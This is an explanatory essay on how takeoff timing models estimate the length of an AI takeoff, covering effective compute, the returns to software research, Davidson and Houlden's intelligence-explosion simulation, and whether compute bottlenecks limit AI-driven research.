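# How research effort, software efficiency and compute determine the length of an AI takeoff

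## What a takeoff timing model calculates

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff timing models are small systems of equations that estimate how many months or years that period lasts. Their inputs are a company's computing power (compute), its research staff and the help it gets from its own AI.

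Modellers often have to estimate how much longer takeoff would last if an AI company had, for example, a tenth of its compute. The question became practical in 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. With a tenth of the compute, takeoff might last ten times as long, since nearly everything an AI company does runs on chips. The increase might also be much smaller, since a company can think harder about which experiments to run. One calculation from 2026 finds that takeoff would last about six times as long.

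### The two milestones

Takeoff time is the time between two milestones, so an estimate means very little unless the modeller names them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* presents Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which measures takeoff from when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do all of them. Davidson also measured takeoff more narrowly, from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development. This gave a slower takeoff, with about a 10% chance of finishing in under a year, 30% in under three years and 70% in under ten. Only the milestones had changed, as his view of how AI progresses was the same in both cases.

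The *AI Futures Model* (2025), the main model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses another set of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. The last is artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the model gives a 26% chance that getting from Automated Coder to ASI takes less than a year, and a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. Lifland then raised those figures by hand to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

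### Measuring the distance

A modeller also needs a scale to measure how far apart two milestones are. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training an AI model with more FLOP generally makes it more capable, and so does training it with better software, which here means better algorithms and better training data. Software efficiency (S) is how much capability a unit of computation yields, relative to the algorithms of a reference year. Effective compute (E) is training computation weighted by the efficiency of the software used, and takeoff models use it to measure capability.

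If 2025 is the reference year and software efficiency rises tenfold by the end of 2026, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new software counts as 10²⁷ FLOP with 2025 software. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, gives tenfold a year as a best guess for the actual rate of software progress, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. According to the essay, the interval is so wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to support a long trend line.

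A single number for software efficiency is a simplification, because it assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of any size. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Some of what looks like better software may therefore come from bigger training runs.

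The basic calculation is the distance between two milestones divided by the speed of progress. If ASI needs a thousand times the effective compute of an Automated Coder, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts three years. Suppose instead that progress speeds up, so that the first tenfold step takes a year, the second half a year and the third a quarter. Takeoff then lasts a year and nine months. The hard part of modeling takeoff is working out how the speed changes between the milestones.

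### The feedback loop

The speed of progress changes because AI helps to make better AI. Modellers use "research effort" (R) to mean everything that goes into the search for better software: the compute researchers use to test ideas, and the labour of both human researchers and AI systems. Better AI supplies more research labour, which leads to better software and so to better AI.

Part of this loop is already running. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of AI agent time for every working day of human labour. But a day of an agent's work is still worth less than a day of a researcher's. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed a person to step in, and people still set the research priorities.

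Once AI does all the research, progress can either accelerate or slow down, outcomes that the researcher Ajeya Cotra named "foom" and "fizzle". Progress accelerates if doubling AI research labour more than doubles software efficiency, because the next round then starts with more than twice the labour. If efficiency less than doubles, each round adds less than the one before and progress slows down. A software intelligence explosion is the accelerating case with compute held fixed, so all the improvement comes from software. AI Futures Project finds both outcomes in its simulations. In some runs the step from Superhuman AI Researcher to ASI takes months, while in others the acceleration dies out and the company needs more chips to reach ASI.

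### Elasticities

An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity in the loop affects the next, as the percentage change in the second for a one per cent change in the first. The most important one for the opening question is the compute elasticity (ε), the percentage change in the pace of software progress when compute for experiments changes by one per cent and software stays at the same level.

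Suppose the elasticity of software progress with respect to experiment compute is 0.4. One per cent more compute then speeds up software progress by about 0.4%. For large changes the elasticity works as an exponent, so ten times the compute gives 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times the pace, and a tenth of the compute gives about 40% of the pace. The same tenfold cut would make progress ten times slower if the elasticity were one, and would have no effect if it were zero.

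The 0.4 covers only experiments, and a company also uses its compute for other things, so we can't conclude from it alone that takeoff would last two and a half times as long.

### Where the compute goes

A company's research compute has three uses in these models, and a cut slows progress by a different route in each.

Researchers run experiments to find out whether an idea works. These experiments need a lot of compute because small tests can be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." With less compute for experiments, a company tests fewer ideas or tests them at scales where the results are less informative, so software efficiency rises more slowly. However, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that companies short of compute have a stronger reason to try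 risky ideas that would save a lot of it, whereas a company with a giant training run at stake tends to stay with methods it trusts.

Running AI researchers also takes compute, so cutting compute reduces research effort by leaving fewer or slower copies at work. A government could also reduce AI labour, and so slow progress, without restricting chips. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that these might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop the next one.

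A company turns its discoveries into capability when it trains the final model. Cutting the compute for this training does not affect the discoveries, but it leaves the company less computation to apply them to, so effective compute grows more slowly.

Final training accounts for well under half of research compute spending at the few companies for which figures exist. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released, so experiments account for only part of the remaining 90% or so at OpenAI. Final training probably has a larger share of the actual FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The figures also come from 2024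 and 2025, before AI agents did much research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that leading companies would move compute towards post-training, synthetic data and research automation.

A company can easily move compute between uses, so a restriction on one model or activity can leave its total compute almost unchanged. In August 2026 OpenAI put extra security restrictions on work with Astra, its most capable model. Over the following week, in the training workloads the company analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. The opening question concerns a tenfold reduction in total compute, and the simplest assumption is that all three uses shrink in proportion.

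A tenfold cut in compute would return the leading company to the amount it had a little less than two years earlier, if its compute had been growing 3.4-fold a year as in the AI 2027 forecast. Spending has risen at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. AI companies made rapid progress with the compute they had two years ago, but they were working on easier improvements then. A company cut back to that amount now would have to look for harder ones.

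### Stocks and flows

A cut in compute affects only what a company does afterward. Economists would say it reduces a flow but leaves the stock unchanged. A stock is an amount that has built up, such as all the computation a company has ever used for training. A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the computation it uses for training each year.

Imagine a company that has used 10²⁷ FLOP for training and uses another 10²⁷ each year. If its training compute is then cut tenfold, it uses 10²⁶ a year, but it keeps its best model and every technique its researchers have found. After a year its total is 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10²⁷ without the cut. Capability keeps rising, but more slowly. Halting growth in compute use is milder than a cut, because the company still adds 10²⁷ FLOP to its total each year.

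Some models, Davidson's among them, mistakenly multiply today's software efficiency by all the training compute a company has accumulated. This treats computation done before a new algorithm existed as if it had used that algorithm. The error is harmless as long as software and compute both grow at steady rates, because it changes effective compute only by a constant factor. After a sudden cut, the rates are no longer steady, and the error starts to affect the model's results.

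### Where the approach comes from

Economists built the core of these models to explain economic growth. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation in which technology advances faster when more effort goes into research, and more slowly as the level of technology rises. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes this equation with two exponents. The parallelisation exponent (λ) measures how much extra research effort at a given moment speeds up progress. It is below one if people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The difficulty exponent (β) measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

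Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used the ratio of the two, λ/β, in a 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find. They found a ratio of about 0.32 for the United States economy as a whole, which means that doubling all the research ever done raises productivity by roughly a quarter. Epoch AI repeated the estimate and got a lower figure, 0.25. For software, the same ratio is called the returns to software research (r), and it is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

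In Jones's setting, better technology does not by itself produce more researchers, but in AI it may, and allowing for this is the main change that takeoff modellers made to the economics. They combined the economics with an older line of forecasting that, according to AI Futures Project, began with estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. Cotra's 2020 report estimated the compute needed to train something comparable and converted algorithmic progress into effective compute. Davidson's model then let AI take over a growing share of research tasks. *GATE* (2025) does the same and also tracks investment, savings and economic output. The AI Futures Model dropped the comparison with the brain and extrapolates from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete.

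### The steps of the calculation

To get from these pieces to an answer, a modeller has to:

1. Name the two milestones and say how much effective compute separates them.
2. Write down the equation that turns research effort into software progress.
3. Decide how compute and labour combine into research effort. Much depends on how far extra AI researchers can make up for missing experiments, which the elasticity of substitution (σ) measures.
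4. Estimate the returns to software research from past progress. Data are thin, and AI Futures Project admits that some of the parameters in its own model are intuitive guesses.
5. Allow for the period in which AI can do some research tasks and people still have to do the others.
6. Add the training of new models, so that better software raises effective compute and the resulting AI adds to research effort.
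7. Run the model twice from the first milestone, once with the compute the company would have had and once with less. The second takeoff time divided by the first is the slowdown factor (N).
8. Change the assumptions one at a time and see how far N moves.

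## The equation that links research effort to software progress

Takeoff modellers take their central equation almost unchanged from Jones's work on economic growth. For software, it reads:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

Economists call this equation a law of motion because it gives the speed at which software efficiency (S) changes from its current level. The growth rate is the change as a proportion of that level, so if S rises from 100 to 103 in a month, its growth rate is 3% a month.

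The term R^λ is the gain from research effort, after allowing for duplicated work. When the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and increasing it tenfold makes progress about four times as fast.

The term S^(−β) represents how progress slows once the easy improvements have been found. If the difficulty exponent β is 0.5, the same research effort produces 71% of the original pace of progress when S has doubled, and half when S has quadrupled.

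Modellers set the constant θ so that the equation matches the initial pace of progress. Epoch AI points out that θ affects how fast software improves but not whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down.

### Why progress can be steady

If a company kept its research effort constant and β were 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency (S) would take about 1.4 times as long as the one before. For S to grow at a steady rate, research effort has to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the resulting growth rate of S as λ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by β. Since λ/β is the returns to software research (r), software efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort. If r is 1.2 and research effort doubles every year, software efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year, a 2.3-fold improvement.

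Modellers can therefore estimate r from history by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. But they can't estimate λ and β separately from a steady trend, because an industry with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5 would show the same steady growth as one with λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI takes over all the research while the company's compute stays fixed. The number of AI researchers the company can run is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so doubling S doubles the research workforce. If research effort consists only of this workforce, then R = c × S, where c is the fixed compute. Putting that into the law of motion gives

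growth rate of S = θ × c^λ × S^(λ−β)

Everything except S is now constant, so whether progress speeds up depends on the exponent λ − β. Doubling S multiplies the pace by 2^λ because it adds researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than one. If r is below one, progress slows down, and if r is exactly one, software keeps growing at the same exponential rate. Epoch AI cautions that this derivation makes acceleration look easier than it is, because it leaves out experiments, which need compute that the company can't expand.

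A higher growth rate means a shorter doubling time, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.2, but each doubling takes about 0.97 times as long. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long.

These small differences add up. The table shows the total time if the first doubling takes one month. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take ten months and twenty would take twenty.

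| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First 10 doublings | First 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 months | 11.2 months |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 8.6 months | 14.7 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 13.9 months | 41.8 months |

With r at 1.2, the pace quadruples after twenty doublings if β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, but only doubles if β is 0.25 and λ is 0.3. The change in pace depends on β − λ, which equals β × (1 − r). Whether progress speeds up therefore depends only on r, but how quickly it speeds up also depends on β. A modeller who has estimated r from a steady historical trend still needs a separate estimate of β to work out how quickly the pace will change.

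If r is only slightly above one, the acceleration can be very slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an example in which λ exceeds β by 0.39 and the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings of software. With a gap of 0.1, as in the top row of the table, the same rise takes 33 doublings, or a ten-billion-fold improvement in software. With a gap of 0.05 it takes 66 doublings, and software may well reach its limits before then.

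### Infinite progress and other oddities

When r is above one, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Software efficiency would become infinite after about 15 months in the top row of the table and after about 29 months in the middle row. Since efficiency cannot become infinite, the equation must stop describing reality before then.

The equation leaves out the time it takes to turn a discovery into a better AI researcher. It assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately, but a company may have to train a new model first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one cycle of this feedback the generation time, and shows that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a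 year, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is.

The same paper describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. This would happen if, for example, each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, because they learned a little from each other's work. This case is narrow, according to the paper, since even slight duplication of work or a slight rise in the difficulty of research could prevent it.

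The derivation also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, which isn't true while people still do much of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more general condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than one. The first is r, the second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the third is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when software improves by 1%. If the product of the second and third were a half, r would have to be above two.

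The paper includes a rough check against the past two years, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI benchmarks. To pass the threshold, each extra point on the index would have to be worth about 15% more research effort. Even if AI had already made research four times as productive, which the paper describes as very likely an overestimate, each point would have been worth only about 9%. The check covers AI that assists researchers, and the number could be quite different once AI replaces them.

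### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

If R equals c × S, the law of motion includes the number of AI researchers but not how smart they are. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to include both. They count an improvement as one doubling of software if it is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI, whether it makes the AI cheaper, faster or smarter.

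Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast as a human, so research labour rises 900-fold. Compute stays fixed from then on. They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
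| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, but they attribute only half of software progress to labour. They attribute the other half to experiments, which can't expand when compute is fixed. Extra labour therefore has an exponent of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, which replaces λ in the doubling-time calculation. They define r as this exponent divided by β. Their median β is 0.25, so the simulation begins like the middle row of the earlier table, with each doubling taking 0.97 times as long as the last.

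Davidson and Houlden compared several kinds of evidence to estimate the initial speed-up. Surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10, 21 and 28 times, depending on the question. AI 2027's forecasters had estimated 5 times for an AI that is better than people only at coding, and 417 times for one that outdoes the best human researchers at everything. Davidson and Houlden also calculated the speed-up from their own equation. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, while having researchers think 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Adding researchers helps less because some of their work overlaps. Together, the two changes give a speed-up of 15 times. They chose a lower median of 8 because they expected weaker AI systems to have already found many of the easy improvements by then.

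### How they reach an r of 1.2

The estimate of r begins with data on image recognition and goes through five adjustments:

1. Epoch AI had estimated that the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. This gives a starting value of 1.4.
2. More efficient training also allows a company to train smarter AI. Small machine learning experiments suggested that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2, which raises r to 2.8.
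3. Companies also improve models after the main training run, for example with fine-tuning and better prompts. This raises r to about 4.
4. Past researchers had more and more compute for experiments, but the AI researchers in the simulation don't. This lowers r to 3.
5. Past researchers could also look for algorithms that work only on larger computers, and each increase in scale brought new easy improvements. OpenAI had measured progress at a fixed level of capability, which largely removes this effect, and found a doubling every 16 months where Epoch AI had found one every 9. Multiplying by 9/16 lowers r to about 1.7.
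6. Returns will probably get worse as software improves between now and full automation. An allowance for progress up to 2030 lowers r to 1.2.

The estimate of r is close enough to one that a single judgement can change the conclusion. If Davidson and Houlden had used 1.7 instead of 2 in the second step and made the same proportional adjustments afterwards, r would have been almost exactly one, and progress would not accelerate.

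To allow for this uncertainty, they give r a range from a third of the median to three times the median. Within that range, r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. About 58% of the distribution lies above one, which gives their roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates. That figure reflects the range they chose around a rough estimate and isn't separate evidence for acceleration.

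They also estimated r by counting only improvements that make AI cheaper to run, not those that make it smarter. This gave a value between 1 and 2 before adjusting for fixed compute or worsening returns.

### How the limits end the acceleration

Software efficiency can't improve forever, because expert-level thought needs some minimum amount of compute. To guess how far away the limit is, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP. Software would then have to become ten thousand times as efficient just to match human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

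Davidson and Houlden then guess how much better than the human brain a learning system could be. The brain may get far too little data for its size (a possible gain of 10 to 100,000 times), people learn from poor material (3 to 300 times), and evolution may have missed better learning algorithms (3 to 30 times). These and several smaller gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the distance to human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

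In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero when software reaches its limit. Progress stops accelerating once r drops below one. If r starts at 1.2, this happens a sixth of the way to the limit, counted in doublings, and if r starts at 2.4, it happens a little over halfway. Davidson and Houlden admit that r could fall much faster or stay high until software is almost at its limit.

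In a run with every input at its median, software progress initially speeds up by a factor of 8. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so the next doubling takes about 11 days. The pace then rises for roughly three months, peaking about a sixth above where it started. After that it falls, and by the end of the year a doubling takes more than a month. Software doubles about 26 times in that year, which would have taken six and a half years at the old rate of four doublings a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so these doublings equal a little over three years of overall AI progress.

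In this run, nearly all of the extra speed comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop adds little. Later in the year, progress is slower than it was right after automation.

### The results

Across all their runs, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. The chances of the same progress in four months are about 40% and 10%, respectively. They assume that chips and software together normally increase effective compute tenfold a year, so three years of progress means a thousandfold increase.

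To fit three years into one, software has to improve six times as fast as before on average. About 60% of the initial speed-ups in Davidson and Houlden's range are already that large, so the feedback loop has to add little as long as progress doesn't slow down too soon. Fitting ten years into one requires an average of twenty times the old pace. To reach that average, progress usually has to keep accelerating for a long time, so the limits must be more than about ten orders of magnitude away and r must stay high until software gets close to them. They consider this combination plausible but unlikely.

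Their median forecast is slower than AI 2027's. They roughly calculate that their simulation gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than in that scenario's median case.

They also tested what happens if the company has to retrain its AI from scratch as it improves. Each time software progress doubles in speed, the company has to halve the length of its training runs, which uses up one doubling of software efficiency. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software efficiency, it now takes six. The chances of making three years of progress in one year, or ten years in one, hardly changed. Retraining slows the acceleration but also softens the later slowdown, because a company whose progress is slowing has time for longer training runs again.

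### Are the inputs just guesses?

The simulation drew criticism for looking more rigorous than its evidence allows. One critic asked why better learning algorithms should give a gain of 3 to 30 times, and not 300 times or three million, when known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The same critic noted that much of the evidence for the initial speed-up consisted of guesses from a handful of AI company employees, and worried that readers who saw probabilities from a large simulation would assume they rested on strong evidence.

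Davidson agreed that the guess about learning algorithms was especially ungrounded, and that the range for the limits of software should be wider, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it estimates. But he disagreed that the model itself is too elaborate. It comes down to four lines of code, and most of the paper is about estimating the inputs. He argued that the simulation helps him understand what his own guesses imply and lets other people enter theirs.

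Davidson seems right that it is better to write the guesses down than to leave them vague, because readers can then see which results depend on which guess. When another reader questioned the limits, he raised the upper bound on gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude and ran the simulation again. The chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one rose by about ten percentage points from around 15%. The three-year figure depends mainly on the initial speed-up. That speed-up is also partly guesswork, but several methods gave roughly similar estimates of it.

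Another objection is that smarter AI can't be treated as more copies of the same AI. A few months into a software intelligence explosion, the best AI might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would reach. Davidson replied that he estimates the value of small improvements in ability and assumes that each further improvement speeds up research by the same proportion. The number of copies is then only a unit of measurement. This works if the proportion stays the same far beyond the human range, but all the data come from within that range.

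*the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues more broadly that studies using Jones's equation have relied on flawed data and models. It says experts disagree so much about a software intelligence explosion because nobody has strong evidence either way, and that better evidence would have to come from experiments on AI research itself.

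## How compute and labour combine into research effort

Research effort (R) combines the compute a company uses for experiments (K) with the labour of its human and AI researchers (L). The law of motion takes R as a single number, so a modeller needs a formula to calculate it from K and L. The choice of formula matters little while compute and labour grow together, but it matters a great deal when AI multiplies labour a thousandfold and compute stays fixed.

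### The Cobb-Douglas function

The simplest option is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists have long used to describe the output of factories and whole economies:

R = K^α × L^(1−α)

The weight α lies between zero and one. One per cent more experiment compute raises research effort (R) by α per cent, however much compute and labour the company already has. Because the law of motion raises R to the power λ, the compute elasticity of software progress (ε) is λ × α. If λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, ε is 0.3, so a tenfold cut in experiment compute roughly halves the pace of software progress.

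Modellers can estimate α from spending. A company that minimises its costs moves money between chips and staff until an extra dollar buys the same amount of research effort either way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets the exponent on labour at 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in data from the US National Science Foundation.

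AI companies spend more of their money on equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If all the rest counted as experiment compute, α would be about two thirds instead of 0.3. A tenfold cut in experiment compute would then reduce research effort to 22% of its original level, instead of 50%.

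Under Cobb-Douglas, labour can make up for any shortage of compute. With α at 0.5, a company left with a millionth of its compute could maintain its research effort by employing a million times as many researchers. That is hard to believe in a field where people learn what works by running experiments.

### The CES function

The usual alternative is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

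R = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The new parameter ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. It corresponds to the elasticity of substitution (σ) through

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

This relation follows from the same company minimising its costs. Under CES, an extra unit of labour adds (1 − α)/α × (K/L)^(1−ρ) times as much research effort as an extra unit of compute. The company adjusts K/L until this ratio equals the price of labour divided by the price of compute. K/L is therefore proportional to that relative price raised to the power 1/(1 − ρ), and this exponent is σ. If σ is 0.5 and labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the company uses about 0.5% more compute per researcher.

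When ρ is zero, σ is one and the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is positive, σ is above one and the inputs are substitutes, so research could continue with only one of them. When ρ is negative, σ is below one and the inputs are complements, so extra labour helps less and less if compute doesn't grow with it.

Tom Davidson works through an example with complements in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation where he works. He fixes compute at 1, gives both inputs equal weight and sets ρ at −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. The formula becomes

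R = [0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

With one unit of labour, R is 1. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the bracket shrinks towards 0.5. R therefore approaches but never exceeds 0.5^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32.

| Labour (L) | R under Cobb-Douglas | R under CES, ρ = −0.2 | Rise in R under CES from 1% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.61% |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.72% |
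| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 0.80% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 0.91% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 1.00% |

Research effort approaches the ceiling slowly, and multiplying labour by 100,000 raises it only to 20. The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. Davidson treats the formula's output as the pace of software progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If λ is 0.6, the ceilings on the pace are much lower.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling on R | Ceiling on the pace if λ = 0.6 |
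|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 16 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 0 | 1 | None | None |

The ceiling on research effort also depends heavily on α, though Davidson calls α less important than ρ for his purposes. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is about 410 if compute has a weight of 0.3 and about 6 if it has a weight of 0.7.

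### How the compute elasticity changes

Under CES, the percentage rise in research effort from one per cent more compute is

α × K^ρ / [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]

This is compute's share of the sum inside the brackets. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as labour grows, so compute's share rises towards one. In the last column of the first table, the share rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as labour grows a thousandfold. Multiplying the share by λ gives the compute elasticity of software progress. With λ at 0.6, this elasticity rises from 0.3 to 0.48 and would approach 0.6 with unlimited labour.

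A cut in experiment compute can therefore slow progress more during takeoff than it would today. In the worked example, a tenfold cut reduces the pace of progress to 46% of its original level when labour is 1, but to 32% when labour is 1,000. Under Cobb-Douglas, it reduces the pace to 50% in both cases. If the inputs were substitutes, the elasticity would fall as labour grew, so the cut would slow progress less.

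These figures assume that labour stays the same, which is roughly right while people do most of the research. Once AI does all of it, the researchers run on chips too, so a tenfold cut in total compute reduces both K and L tenfold. Research effort also falls tenfold, whatever σ is, because both functions scale in proportion when all inputs change by the same factor. With λ at 0.6, progress slows to 25% of its previous pace. A cut in total compute would therefore slow progress more after automation than before it, even under Cobb-Douglas.

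### When acceleration stops

The choice of function also decides whether a software intelligence explosion can keep going. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what it takes for software progress to accelerate without limit when AI does all the research and compute stays fixed:

- If compute and labour are substitutes, λ has to be greater than β.
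- Under Cobb-Douglas, λ × (1 − α) has to be greater than β. With α at 0.5, this means that the returns to software research (r = λ/β) have to be above two. Davidson and Houlden had already made this adjustment when they used 0.3 instead of 0.6 as the exponent on labour.
- If they are complements, β has to be negative, so that improvements get easier to find as software advances. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

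Progress can still accelerate for a while if compute and labour are complements. It accelerates as long as λ times the labour elasticity of research effort exceeds β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, the median values in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the labour elasticity has to stay above 0.42. If it starts at 0.5, it falls below 0.42 once labour has grown about fivefold when ρ is −0.2, 29-fold when ρ is −0.1, and about 840-fold when ρ is −0.05.

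Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with a 900-fold jump in labour. If their median case had used a ρ below about −0.05, with equal weights before the jump, software progress would have started slowing right after automation. It would still have been much faster than before automation, about four times as fast with ρ at −0.2. This rough calculation treats faster thinking as equivalent to more researchers and assumes that experiments keep needing the same amount of compute. Even so, their estimated chance of acceleration depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured well.

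### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Some modellers do not address how compute and labour combine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model, although the author acknowledges that such compute could be a strong complement to labour. Modellers who do take a position disagree mainly about whether evidence from other industries applies to AI.

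Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that the need for experiments is a bottleneck. Epoch thinks a software-only acceleration would be about as likely as not if research needed only labour, but research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields Epoch has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch takes this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledges that it doesn't show how far labour could replace them.

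The value used for σ comes from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 0.7. According to Epoch AI, a value that low would end any software-only acceleration before software became ten times as efficient.

Davidson writes that he isn't sure how they reached that figure, but a similar one is easy to get. With σ at 0.7, λ at 0.6, β at 0.25 and equal weights at the start, acceleration ends once AI labour has little more than doubled. Even with β at 0.15, it ends once AI labour has grown about 13-fold. If the manufacturing estimate applied to AI research, Epoch AI's conclusion would be about right.

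They also point out that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, but scientific progress didn't take off. They treat this as indirect evidence because it concerns how research tasks depend on each other, not how labour depends on experiments. The evidence is also dated, since they were writing in early 2025 and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

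Epoch AI's researchers concede that their evidence is too poor to rule out a σ of one or more in AI research. They still think people should treat a software-only acceleration as unlikely by default.

### Does the manufacturing estimate apply?

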